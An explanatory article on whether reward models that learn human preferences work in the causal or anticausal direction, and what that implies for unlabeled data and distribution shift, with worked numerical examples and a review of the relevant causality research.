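# Does learning human preferences run in the causal or anticausal direction?

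## Reward models and the two directions of learning

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer's quality with a single number. Developers train it on human judgments, then use it to steer a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, towards answers that people prefer. Research on causality distinguishes causal learning, which predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal learning, which predicts a cause from its effect. The difference matters in practice because, according to theory, it affects whether unlabeled data improves a model and which changes in the data make its predictions worse. Reward models can be causal or anticausal, depending on how the training data was produced.

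An answer pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a record of which is preferred. In one example, the prompt is "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I do?" One answer suggests having a friendly talk with the neighbour and, if that fails, filing a noise complaint. The other suggests playing loud music at the wall until the neighbour gives in. The record marks the friendly answer as preferred. The direction of learning depends on whether the text or the preference came first.

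In preference data, the text usually comes before the label. A language model writes two answers, and then a person reads them and picks one. *RLCD* (2023), a method for generating preference data with a language model, reverses this order. The model writes one answer under an instruction to be harmless and the other under an instruction to be harmful, and the two instructions can be identical except for that word. The answer written under the harmless instruction is the winner, so the label is set before the model writes anything. Both methods produce a prompt, a winner and a loser, so the format of the data doesn't show which came first.

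### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a three-step pipeline. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. The language model produces answers, the reward model rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

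*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI carried out the middle step for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors and used some 33,000 prompts, which came from users of its API and from the contractors themselves. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers that a model had already written. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a good part of what the reward model had to fit was disagreement between people.

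Each comparison supplies a prompt, two answers and a label L, the recorded verdict. The reward model gives the answers the scores r1 and r2. To get from scores to a verdict, developers normally rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how the chance of winning depends on the scores:

P(first wins) = e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r1 gives the form with σ, the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, since only the difference matters. More generally, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves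 the fit unchanged. Whether a 3 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another therefore cannot be determined from the comparisons alone. The InstructGPT team set the overall level by shifting the scores so that the example answers written by contractors averaged zero.

Training lowers the average of a loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser).

If the model puts the winner two points ahead, the loss is about 0.13. If it puts the winner two points behind, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores towards the right order. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) still describes this objective as typical. The network is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. Some developers instead train a preference classifier, which predicts the verdict directly without separate scores.

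The finished reward model can then score millions of new answers in place of the contractors, including answers no person will read, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards the ones that score highly. InstructGPT's training also included a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert explains that this kind of preference tuning is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. It is used mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to write down as rules.

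### What counts as the cause

Which of two things is the cause depends on what happens when we intervene on them. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) defines X as having a causal effect on Y if there are two values of X that give different distributions of Y when we set X to them. Setting a value is different from observing it. For example, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Causal Representation Learning*).

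The causal relation between two variables normally runs in only one direction. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (Marx and Vreeken, 2021) illustrates this with a city's altitude and temperature. Altitude is the cause, because lifting the city into the air would change its temperature, while turning on the heating in every house would warm the city without changing its altitude.

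The same test applies to the barking dog example. If somebody rewrites the friendly answer to insult the person asking before a rater compares the two answers, the verdict may well change. If somebody changes the recorded verdict afterwards, the answers stay the same, so the text is the cause and the label is the effect. In *RLCD*'s data, the direction is reversed. Changing "harmless" to "harmful" in the instruction makes the model write a different answer, but editing the text later doesn't change the label, because nobody judges the answer again.

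*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) applies this test to language data and adds a rule of thumb that the earlier item is usually the cause if someone produced the later one based on it. If both came from a third source, their order in time is little evidence of causal direction.

The terms causal and anticausal learning come from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). In causal learning, the model's input, X, causes what it has to predict, Y. The paper's example is predicting a splicing pattern from a genetic sequence. Splicing is the step in which a cell cuts pieces out of the RNA copy of a gene and joins the rest. The sequence is the cause and the splicing pattern is its effect.

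In anticausal learning, Y causes X. In handwriting, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 (Y) moves the hand that produces the image (X). A program that reads the digit from the image infers the cause from its effect, which is a common task in machine learning. Programs for causal and anticausal learning both compute Y from X, so "direction" refers to the process that made the data, not to the computation.

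### The independence of mechanisms

The direction of learning matters because of a further assumption, the independence of mechanisms. Under this assumption, the distribution of a cause and the process that turns it into its effect carry no information about each other, and each can change without the other.

The splicing case shows why one might believe this. Genomes differ between species, but the machinery that cuts and joins sequences has changed little through evolution, so there is no reason to expect cells to process sequences differently just because the sequences differ. Similarly, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland are at different altitudes, but the expected temperature at a given altitude is similar in both countries because the same physics produces it. For language data, Jin and colleagues give the example of one person asking a question and a stranger answering it.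 One could replace either person without affecting the other.

Janzing and Schölkopf, in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008), gave the assumption a mathematical form. Let P(C) be the distribution of the cause and P(E|C) the mechanism, meaning the chance of each effect given each cause. Let K stand for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object; in other words, its shortest complete description. Then independence of mechanisms says that

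K(P(C,E)) = K(P(C)) + K(P(E|C)), up to a constant.

The constant allows for the choice of machine that runs the programs. The shortest description of cause and effect together describes the cause and then the mechanism. Knowing either the cause or the mechanism does not help to shorten the description of the other.

One can also factor the same joint distribution backwards, into P(E) and P(C|E), but these two pieces usually depend on some of the same facts. For example, suppose a certain ambiguous stroke appears in 10% of handwritten 1s and 5% of handwritten 7s. If people write the two digits equally often, a digit with that stroke is a 1 with probability two thirds. If they write 7s four times as often as 1s, the probability drops to one third, even though the way they write each digit hasn't changed. The rule for inferring the digit from the image depends on how common each digit is, and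 so does the overall distribution of images.

Janzing and Schölkopf compare the description lengths of the two directions in an example. A fair coin decides which of two bell curves a measurement comes from. The curves are centred at μ − λ and μ + λ and share a width σ (here a number, unlike the function above). In the forward direction, from coin to measurement, the coin takes almost nothing to describe, and the curves take the three numbers μ, λ and σ, once each. In the backward direction, the measurements form a distribution with two humps, which already takes all three numbers to describe. The rule for guessing the coin from a measurement is an S-shaped curve centred on μ, with a steepness that depends on λ/σ², so the backward description includes μ and λ/σ² twice.

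If the coin stands for a label and the measurement stands for some property of the text, such as its rudeness, this example becomes a small model of label-first data, in which somebody fixes the label before the text exists. Someone who has seen only the two humps, without any labels, knows roughly where to draw the line between the groups, so unlabeled data can help an anticausal learner.

The overlap also occurs with distributions other than bell curves. If a cause can have any of N distributions and a mechanism can take any of M forms, the effect may have up to N × M different distributions, and so may the backward rule, since each depends on both choices. The asymmetry usually holds, but Marx and Vreeken note that it can vanish when the mechanism is linear and both the cause and the noise follow a Gaussian bell curve.

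The formula expresses a principle but cannot be used for measurement, because no program can compute K in general. Even a coin's exact distribution has no finite description if its chance of heads is an uncomputable number, so Janzing and Schölkopf suggest describing probabilities only to some chosen accuracy. The asymmetry also applies only to distributions, not to individual strings of data. For two strings, the shortest joint description has the same length whichever one comes first, again up to a constant.

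The independence assumption can be false. Jin and colleagues point out that a teacher who knows the class will fit the questions to the pupils. Questions and answers then no longer come from separate processes. The same problem can arise in reward modelling. The InstructGPT team could repeat its cycle, collecting new comparisons on answers from a model that earlier comparisons had already shaped. Such answers would probably reflect the raters' preferences to some degree before any rater saw them. How much this matters in practice is an empirical question, but it is a reason to treat independence as an approximation here.

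The independence claim is about two processes, how answers are produced and how people judge them. Cause and effect themselves can still be statistically dependent. Altitude and temperature are closely related, and a reward model could learn nothing if a rater's verdict didn't depend on the text. Statistical dependence has no direction. On average, learning whether a customer owns a laptop reduces uncertainty about whether they bought a laptop bag by exactly as much as learning about the bag reduces uncertainty about the laptop, even though the laptop creates the need for the bag.

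### Predicting a label and inferring what lies behind it

"Learning preferences" can mean predicting which answer a person will mark as better or finding out what the person values. People easily switch between these meanings, and the causal direction may change when they do.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw a graph in which arrows run from the prompt and the two answers to two hidden rewards, the worth the rater privately assigns to each answer, and from those rewards to the label. Predicting the label from the text follows the arrows, while inferring from the label what the rater cares about goes against them, because the rater's values helped produce the label.

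In the sense of Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, the direction of learning depends on what the trained model takes in and what it predicts. A reward model that takes in text and predicts a verdict on it works in the causal direction, because the verdict is a response to the text. A robot that watches a person act and estimates the person's goal works in the anticausal direction, since it takes in an effect and predicts its cause. Training a reward model recovers hidden rewards from recorded choices, but that doesn't make all reward modelling anticausal. Fitting any model, including the splicing model, means working back from recorded outcomes to the rule that produced them.

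Intent classification, the task of sorting messages by what the writer wants, can be causal or anticausal depending on how the messages are labeled. If writers state their intent before they write, the intent causes the text, and the classifier learns anticausally. If other people read the finished messages and assign the intents, the text causes the label, and the same classifier trained on the same messages learns causally. The InstructGPT contractors were in the position of those readers. They had to infer from the prompt alone what a user wanted, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that their reading could differ from what the user meant. The prompt was an effect of the user's intent and a cause of the contractor's judgment of that intent.

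### Three graphs

A principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gives three basic explanations for a statistical dependence between two variables, X and Y. X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or a third factor may cause both. The following graphs show these three cases for text and label.

| Graph | How such data can arise | Kind of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| text → label | A rater reads two finished answers and picks one | Causal |
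| label → text | An instruction fixes the winner, then a model writes the answers | Anticausal |
| text ← third factor → label | Something unrecorded shapes both the text and the judgment | Confounded |

Most work on reward models assumes that the text causes the label, often without discussing this assumption. For instance, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) draws arrows from features of the prompt and answer to the reward, including some features that shouldn't matter, such as length.

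The third factor in the last graph is a confounder, an unrecorded common cause of the text and the label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use expertise as an example. Doctors ask a chatbot more specialised medical questions than other people do, receive answers full of jargon, and also like such answers better. When users write the prompts and then judge the replies, expertise influences both the text and the label. The text still affects the label, so this example combines text → label with a common cause, as real data sets often will. When Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues re-analysed other researchers' published results, they grouped confounded data with anticausal data because in both, the distribution of inputs may carry information about the rule for predicting the label.

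With only two variables and no further assumptions, no amount of passively collected data is enough to distinguish the three graphs, because each can produce the same joint distributions. Distinguishing them requires knowing how the data was produced. For example, in the method that *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* analyses, a model writes N answers to a prompt, the best becomes the winner, and the loser is either the worst or a random pick from the rest. Every text existed before anyone judged it, so the arrow runs from text to label. But the judgment also decided which texts entered the data set, and this selection can create associations between text and label that neither the writing nor the judging would have produced alone.

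## What the direction predicts about unlabeled data and changed distributions

The independence of mechanisms implies two predictions about a model that reads text and predicts a label. Unlabeled text can improve the model only if learning is anticausal. When the kind of text changes, the old rule for predicting labels from text should stay valid only if learning is causal. Schölkopf and colleagues derived both predictions in a few lines, and later work has added rates, exceptions and a version for data that mixes the two directions.

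### Deriving the predictions

In semi-supervised learning, a developer has a few labeled examples and many unlabeled inputs. The unlabeled inputs improve the estimate of P(X), the distribution of inputs, but the developer wants to estimate P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. The unlabeled inputs therefore help only if P(X) carries some information about P(Y|X).

In causal learning, unlabeled data carries no information about P(Y|X), because P(X) is the distribution of the cause and P(Y|X) is the mechanism. For example, a million unrated answers show how chatbots write but not what raters think of the writing.

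In anticausal learning, the label's own distribution P(Y) and the mechanism P(X|Y) are the independent pieces. Both of the other quantities are built from them:

P(X) = Σ P(y) P(X|y), summed over all labels y

P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y) / P(X)

So anything we learn about the two pieces from unlabeled inputs is also information about P(Y|X). An improvement is possible but not guaranteed, because different pieces can sometimes add up to the same P(X).

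The second prediction is about what happens when the distribution of the inputs changes. In causal learning, the inputs are causes, and a change in the causes gives no reason to expect a change in the mechanism, so P(Y|X) should stay the same. This case is called covariate shift. In anticausal learning, the inputs are effects, so their distribution can change only if P(Y) or P(X|Y) changes, and either change normally alters P(Y|X) too. If only P(Y) changes, which is called label shift, P(X|Y) stays the same and the second formula gives the new P(Y|X).

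Researchers in semi-supervised learning already relied on assumptions that, as Schölkopf and colleagues point out, link P(X) to P(Y|X). The cluster assumption says that inputs in the same cluster have the same label. The low-density assumption says that the boundary between two labels runs through a region with few inputs. There is a reason to expect such a link in anticausal learning, because each label produces its own cluster, but in causal learning it would be a coincidence.

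### Two worlds with the same label rule

Two data sets can require the same reward model and still differ in both respects. For example, suppose two numbers describe each answer: how well it solves the user's problem and how formal it sounds.

In the label-first world, an instruction determines whether an answer will be good or bad before anyone writes it. Good answers have features μ + noise and bad answers have features −μ + noise, where μ = (1, 0) and the noise has variance 1 in each feature. Only the first feature therefore depends on quality. Each pair contains one good and one bad answer in random order.

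Let d be the first answer's features minus the second's. On average, d is (2, 0) if the first answer is good and (−2, 0) if it is bad. The noise of the two answers adds up to a variance of 2 in each feature, so the average square of d is 4 + 2 = 6 for the first feature and 2 for the second. Someone who has many unlabeled pairs and knows that the noise is equal in both features can therefore conclude that quality lies along the first. They can't tell which end is good, because swapping good and bad would leave the distribution of d unchanged. A few labels are enough to find out, since the winner of a single labeled pair has the higher first feature 92% of the time, and the average of winner minus loser over three pairs is positive in that feature more than 99% of the time.

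The rule for predicting the winner follows from the two bell curves. Write v for the variance of the noise in one answer. Since either answer is equally likely to be the good one, the log-odds that the first wins are

log P(d | first wins) − log P(d | second wins) = (|d + 2μ|² − |d − 2μ|²) / 4v = 2μ·d / v.

With v = 1 this is 2d₁, where d₁ is the difference in the first feature. The first answer wins with probability σ(2d₁), which is exactly a Bradley–Terry model where an answer's reward is twice its first feature.

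In the judgment world, a language model writes all answers from one distribution, with no winner fixed in advance. Each feature again has variance 1, so d has variance 2 in both. A rater then reads each pair and picks the first answer with probability σ(2d₁). This is the same label rule as before, so with enough labels a developer would learn the same reward model. But the unlabeled pairs now form a round cloud. The cloud would be the same if the rater cared only about formality, so no number of unlabeled pairs can show which feature matters.

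The low-density assumption also fits the label-first world better than the judgment world. In the label-first world, d₁ has two humps near −2 and 2, and the boundary between the labels lies at zero, where the density dips to about 72% of its peak. In the judgment world, d₁ has a single hump that peaks at zero, where the boundary also lies, so a method that looked for a sparse region would avoid the boundary.

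If the noise variance rises from 1 to 4, as might happen when a different language model writes the answers less consistently, the slope of the rule in the label-first world drops from 2 to 2/4 = 0.5. An answer that leads by two points on the first feature then wins 73% of the time, down from 98%. In the judgment world, the answers are also more spread out, but the rater applies the same standard, so the slope stays at 2 and that answer still wins 98% of the time.

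A reward model trained in the original label-first world would still rank the answers correctly after this change, but it would be overconfident. With more than one useful feature, the correct order can change as well. Let μ be (1, 1), so that both features indicate quality, and let the noise rise to 4 in the first feature only. The weights go from (2, 2) to (0.5, 2). For an answer that is two points ahead on the first feature and one point behind on the second, the log-odds of winning fall from 2 to −1, so it is now more likely to lose. In the original example, however, extra noise in formality alone would not change the rule, because formality has no weight in it.

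In the label-first world, the developer can also correct the model without new labels. When all the noise has variance 4, the average squares of d in the new unlabeled pairs are 12 and 8. The 8 is twice the noise variance, so v = 4. The difference between 12 and 8 is four times the squared length of μ, so μ has length 1. The new slope is therefore 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. This works only if the developer knows that the data consists of two equally noisy bell curves. The two humps have merged into one, so a method that looks for a gap between them would find nothing.

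### How fast the error falls

The example assumed enough data to measure averages exactly. *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) derives how quickly the error falls as the data grows. The learner has m labeled examples from an old distribution and n unlabeled inputs from the new distribution on which it will make predictions. They measure this error as excess risk, the learner's average log loss minus that of a predictor that knows the true distribution.

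In the causal setting, the input can take k values, and each value has one parameter that governs its labels. In the anticausal setting, there are k′ labels. Each label has one parameter for the inputs it produces, and one further parameter sets how common the labels are. The distribution of the cause, the mechanism, both, or neither may differ between the old and the new data, which makes four cases for each direction.

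| Direction | Distribution of the cause | Mechanism | Do new unlabeled inputs help? | Do old labeled examples help? | Excess risk shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Changes | Changes | No | No | Does not reach zero |
| Causal | Changes | Same | No | Yes | k/m |
| Causal | Same | Changes | No | No | Does not reach zero |
| Causal | Same | Same | No | Yes | k/m |
| Anticausal | Changes | Changes | Yes | No | (k′ + 1)/n |
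| Anticausal | Changes | Same | Yes | Yes | 1/n + k′/(m + n) |
| Anticausal | Same | Changes | Yes | Yes | k′/n + 1/(m + n) |
| Anticausal | Same | Same | Yes | Yes | (k′ + 1)/(m + n) |

Each fraction is a number of unknown parameters divided by the number of examples that carry information about them. In causal learning, n never appears. In anticausal learning with label shift, for instance, only the new inputs carry information about how common each label has become, so that term is 1/n. Old and new data both carry information about what each label's inputs look like, so that term is k′/(m + n). Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on these rates in the worst case.

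The last row for each direction is ordinary semi-supervised learning, in which nothing changes. With 1,000 labeled examples, 99,000 unlabeled ones and k = k′ = 10, the causal rate is 10/1,000 = 0.01 and the anticausal rate is 11/100,000 = 0.00011, about 90 times smaller. Without the unlabeled examples, the anticausal rate would be 11/1,000 = 0.011, slightly worse than the causal one, so the whole advantage comes from the unlabeled data. With these numbers, the other three anticausal rates are also about 0.00011, because the unlabeled inputs far outnumber the labeled examples.

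The formulas leave out constant factors, so these figures show how the error scales but don't predict its size. An unlabeled example can be less useful than a labeled one, as it was in Wu and colleagues' simulations with two labels and four possible inputs. In causal learning with a changed mechanism, the excess risk stayed at about 0.34 even as they increased the unlabeled inputs from 500 to 16,000. In anticausal learning, the risk fell steadily with more unlabeled inputs, even when both the cause and the mechanism had changed. Under label shift, with the unlabeled inputs fixed at 2,000, adding more of the old labeled examples lowered the risk at first, but then it leveled off.

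The rates hold only if the learner knows which family of distributions the data comes from and there is no confounder. In the causal rows with a rate, every input that occurs in the new data must also have been possible in the old data, so for a reward model, the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of answers that raters never saw.

The most demanding condition, which applies to the anticausal rows, is that the mixture must be identifiable. This means that only one combination of group sizes and within-group distributions could have produced the distribution of unlabeled inputs. A mixture of bell curves meets this condition except that the names of the groups can be swapped, as in the label-first world above. Even the row in which old labels have no value therefore assumes that someone has worked out which group is which. Other mixtures fail the condition. Suppose the only thing recorded about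 each message is whether it contains an insult, and 30% do. If harmless messages never contain insults, perhaps 30% of messages are harmful and all of those contain an insult, or perhaps half are harmful and 60% of those do. More messages would make the 30% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

The theorem also takes the independence of mechanisms as a premise, because it gives the cause and the mechanism separate parameters. How much the data's true direction matters then depends on how well each model fits. *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the analysis, suggests that if models in both directions fit the data, the developer should use the one that learns faster. That advice wouldn't help in the judgment world, where the differences form one bell curve and splitting it into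 two would mean fitting groups that don't exist.

### When one label becomes more common

Label shift is the easiest change to correct. Suppose a preference classifier decides whether messages are harmful, and its data is label-first, meaning that each writer sets out to write either a harmful or a harmless message. Suppose also that writers in the first group are 20 times as likely to produce a certain message as writers in the second. This likelihood ratio depends only on P(X|Y), so it stays the same when harmful messages become more common.

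If 1% of messages are harmful, the odds of harm before reading the message are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 99, a probability of 17%. If 10% are harmful, the odds start at 1 to 9 and become 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. A classifier that blocks messages above 50% should allow this message in the first case and block the same message in the second. To adapt a classifier from the first case to the second, the developer multiplies its odds by 11, the ratio of the new starting odds to the old ones.

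The developer can often estimate the new share of harmful messages without labels. Suppose a filter flags 80% of harmful messages and 4% of harmless ones. If a share p of messages is harmful, the filter flags 0.04 + 0.76p of all messages. If it starts flagging 11.6% of them, p must be 10%. This works because each value of p gives a different flag rate. Schölkopf and colleagues call a mechanism injective if no two distributions of the cause lead to the same distribution of the effect.

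If moderators instead label finished messages, the same correction can make predictions worse. A rise in harmful labels from 1% to 10% may then mean that people are sending more of the kinds of messages moderators object to. The moderators' standard hasn't changed, so a message that had a 17% chance of being labeled harmful still has a 17% chance, and multiplying its odds by 11 would wrongly block it. The rise in harmful labels looks the same in both cases, so the developer needs to know how the labels were produced to decide whether to apply the correction.

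Answer pairs in random order can't undergo label shift. If a coin flip after labeling decides which answer comes first, the first answer wins half the time, however good or bad the answers are and whoever judges them. Flipping the coin before the judgment isn't quite enough, because raters may favour whichever answer they read first. With label shift ruled out, only P(X|Y) can change for label-first pairs, as it does when noise is added in the example. This case corresponds to the row with the rate k′/n + 1/(m + n). The second term comes from learning how common each label is, which the coin flip has already fixed at one half. By this reasoning, old labeled pairs would add little to new unlabeled ones beyond showing which end of the scale is good.

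### Where the predictions weaken

In the causal direction, the true P(Y|X) stays the same under covariate shift, but a model's estimate of it may still fail. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that learning from limited data favours simple functions that fit well where the training inputs were common. Suppose raters like detail up to about 300 words and lose patience after that. If all the training answers have between 50 and 250 words, a straight line fits the verdicts well, but it will give high scores to answers of 600 words. Those scores will be wrong even though the raters' preferences haven't changed, because the training data included no answers that long.

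Unlabeled inputs can also be useful in causal learning when the model is too simple to be right everywhere. Suppose raters approve 90% of answers to coding questions and 30% of poems, and a crude model must use one probability for both. Its best choice is 60% if the two are equally common, but 84% if nine out of ten requests are about code. Unlabeled requests don't show either approval rate, but they do show how common each kind of request is, and the best single probability depends on that.

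For some classifiers, mathematicians have proved that unlabeled inputs lower the loss on those same inputs, whatever the causal direction. This is compatible with the claim that unlabeled causes are useless, though the two appear to conflict, because that claim is about P(Y|X), the prediction for any given input. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) explain in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* that the proofs concern the average loss over all inputs, which depends on P(X).

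*On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (Geiger and Kern, 2025) examines the same question in terms of the learner's prior beliefs. Let θ describe the distribution of the cause and ψ the mechanism. If the learner's prior treats the two as independent, so that p(θ, ψ) = p(θ)p(ψ), they remain independent in its beliefs after it sees the data. All the inputs, labeled or not, inform θ, but only the labeled examples inform ψ.

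A learner whose prior links θ and ψ will draw conclusions about the mechanism from unlabeled causes. In one of the paper's examples, the effect is the cause plus noise, θ is the mean of the cause, and ψ is the mean of the noise. The prior puts both means around 0 with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.75. After the learner sees unlimited causes with a mean of 1 and no effects, its best guess for ψ moves from 0 to 0.75, and its variance for ψ shrinks from 1 to about 0.44. This added confidence about the mechanism comes entirely from the prior.

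Such a prior is harmful if the link isn't real. Geiger and Kern drew the true θ and ψ independently 10,000 times and gave the learner priors that correlated the two to different degrees. The stronger the correlation, the more slowly the learner found the true mechanism, and adding unlabeled causes slowed it further. With a separated prior, unlabeled causes made no difference. This suggests that a reward model developer would need a good reason to assume that raters like whatever chatbots usually write. The developer may have one if the chatbot was trained on earlier ratings.

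Unlabeled answers also carry information about the label rule when a judgment depends on how common something is. *From Dependence to Causation* (Lopez-Paz, 2016) gives the example of precious stones, whose price depends on how the stones are distributed. A rater who values originality would be a similar case. A joke is less funny when it appears in many other answers, so the distribution of answers partly determines the verdict on each one.

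A confounder, such as the users' medical expertise, can have a similar effect. If more doctors sign up for a chatbot, both the mix of questions and answers, P(X), and the average user's judgment of a given answer, P(Y|X), will change.

Geiger and Kern mention a further exception that matters for any language model. Modern networks first learn a general representation of their inputs and then a rule that uses it. Unlabeled inputs can improve the representation even when they contain no information about the rule. A reward model usually starts from a language model trained on a vast amount of unlabeled text, so it already depends on this help. The theory implies only that unlabeled answers can't show which of the qualities a network can already recognise are the ones raters reward.

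### Inputs that include both causes and effects

Many data sets have both causes and effects of the label among their inputs. To diagnose a disease, a doctor uses risk factors such as age and smoking, which may cause it, and symptoms, which it causes. Preference data can have the same form. A chatbot's answer shapes the user's opinion, which shapes the user's next message.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues write X_C for the causes of the label and X_E for its effects. The joint distribution has three independent parts: how common each combination of causes is, P(X_C); the chance of each label given the causes, P(Y|X_C); and the chance of the effects given the label and the causes, P(X_E|Y, X_C).

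The aim is to predict Y from both kinds of input, which requires only the second and third pieces. P(X_C) is the distribution of a cause and says nothing about them, just as in causal learning. But unlabeled data also shows how the effects vary with the causes, and that relation is a mixture of the two pieces that matter:

P(X_E|X_C) = Σ P(y|X_C) P(X_E|y, X_C), summed over all labels y.

All the useful information in unlabeled data is therefore in P(X_E|X_C). If the inputs include no causes, this is the anticausal case. In the causal case the inputs include no effects, so unlabeled data contains no useful information.

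Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's users write a thank-you message after 80% of the answers they find helpful and 10% of the others, whatever the topic. If 59% of answers about cooking receive thanks, then the share of helpful ones, h, satisfies 0.8h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.59, so h is 70%. This estimate requires no labeled cooking answers, but it could not be made from the answers alone, because it relies on the thank-you messages, which are an effect of users' judgments.

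The cluster assumption must change in the same way. Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose the conditional cluster assumption, under which points share a label if they lie in the same cluster of X_E given X_C. In one of their illustrations, the effect is a linear function of the cause, with a different line for each label. The points (−4, −2) and (4, 2) are far apart, but both lie on the line with slope 0.5, so they belong together. Standard methods group points by distance, so they split this data by the sign of the cause and get almost half the labels wrong.

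To use the assumption, the researchers fit one curve per label to the few labeled examples. They then find the unlabeled point closest to either curve, give it that curve's label, refit the curve and repeat until every point has a label. They tested this on three artificial data sets and two medical ones, with 10 or 20 labeled examples and 200 unlabeled ones each time. It was the only method that beat ordinary supervised logistic regression on all five. For heart disease, accuracy rose from 53% to 72%, although a standard semi-supervised method reached 75%. Two other methods based on the same causal reasoning scored only 52% there, probably because they assumed the wrong shape for the distributions. A developer who knows which inputs are causes and which are effects knows where to look in the unlabeled data, but still needs a reasonable guess about what the clusters look like.

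Effects of the label also let a model keep learning from unlabeled data when the causes shift. Methods for covariate shift commonly use the new unlabeled inputs to weight the old labeled examples, then train the final model on the labeled examples alone. Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog argue in *Semi-Generative Modelling* that a model can learn from the unlabeled inputs themselves only if its inputs include both causes and effects of the label. By that argument, a reward model whose inputs are only prompts and answers could use unlabeled conversations from a new group of users to reweight its old comparisons. To learn anything about the new users' judgments from those conversations, it would also need the users' reactions as input.

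## Language tasks whose causal direction is known

These predictions are easiest to test on data whose origin is known. Schölkopf and colleagues made a first attempt by re-analysing published experiments on semi-supervised learning. They judged for themselves whether each data set was causal, anticausal or confounded, or unclear. The clearest result came from 31 regression data sets. Unlabeled data lowered the error in all seven anticausal sets (p = 0.0156, the lowest value their test can give for seven sets) and usually made little difference in the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523). Only four of the 34 classification data sets were causal, and unlabeled data did not significantly improve results on any of them. With so few causal sets, the analysis could easily have missed a small benefit.

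### Sorting tasks by what came first

Jin and colleagues extended the test to language, using the rule of thumb that whichever item came first is the cause. In training data for summarising or parsing, a person reads a finished text and then writes a summary or a grammatical analysis. The text is the cause, so a model that predicts the summary or analysis from it learns causally. Tagging words, extracting facts from a text and describing a table of data in words are also causal. Guessing an author's attributes from a text is anticausal, because the author had them before writing. The researchers also classed predicting a review's sentiment as anticausal, although Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, treats the direction of that task as not evident in advance.

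Other tasks can be causal or anticausal, depending on how the data were collected. For SQuAD, a question-answering data set, annotators received a passage and wrote questions that it answers. The answer came first, so a model that answers the questions learns anticausally. In Natural Questions, the same task is causal because annotators supplied answers to existing search queries. Translation data usually mixes both directions. Some English–Spanish sentence pairs were originally written in English and others in Spanish, and developers commonly train on all of them together.

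### Measuring description lengths

To test the independence of mechanisms itself, Jin and colleagues built a corpus of translations with known originals. They drew on European Parliament speeches, where the speaker's language identifies the original, and on articles from the news site Global Voices. The corpus has six data sets, one for each direction of translation between English and Spanish (81,000 sentence pairs per direction), English and French (16,000), and Spanish and French (15,000).

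Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the researchers estimated how many bits it would take to transmit the text in compressed form. They divided each data set into ten blocks of increasing size. The first block takes log₂V bits per word, where V is the size of the vocabulary, because the receiver has no trained model yet. A model trained on the blocks already sent then predicts the next block, which takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so better predictions mean fewer bits. They used the language model GPT-2 for a text on its own and a translation model for a text given its counterpart.

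If the mechanisms are independent, describing the original and then the translation should take fewer bits than the reverse. The table gives the totals in thousands of bits.

| Data set | Original first | Translation first | Saving from starting with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Spanish | 2,080 | 2,427 | 346 |
| Spanish → English | 3,403 | 3,590 | 186 |
| English → French | 524 | 590 | 65 |
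| French → English | 759 | 703 | −56 |
| Spanish → French | 759 | 811 | 52 |
| French → Spanish | 721 | 761 | 39 |

Five of the six came out as predicted. Guessing by coin flip would get at least five right 11% of the time. For English–Spanish and Spanish–French, starting with the original was shorter, whichever language that was. For English–French, starting with English was shorter both times, so the language seems to have mattered more than the direction. Jin and colleagues suggest the exception may be due to the small data set or to confounding through shared grammar and meaning.

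The sizes of the estimates are a bigger problem. The 81,000 English originals are estimated to take 47,000 bits, or about half a bit per sentence, which is far too little. Their Spanish translations are estimated to take 106,000 bits alone but 2,034,000 bits given the English. Knowing the original can't make the shortest description longer, because one could ignore it. The totals therefore depend almost entirely on the translation models, which predicted the translation better than the original in the same five data sets.

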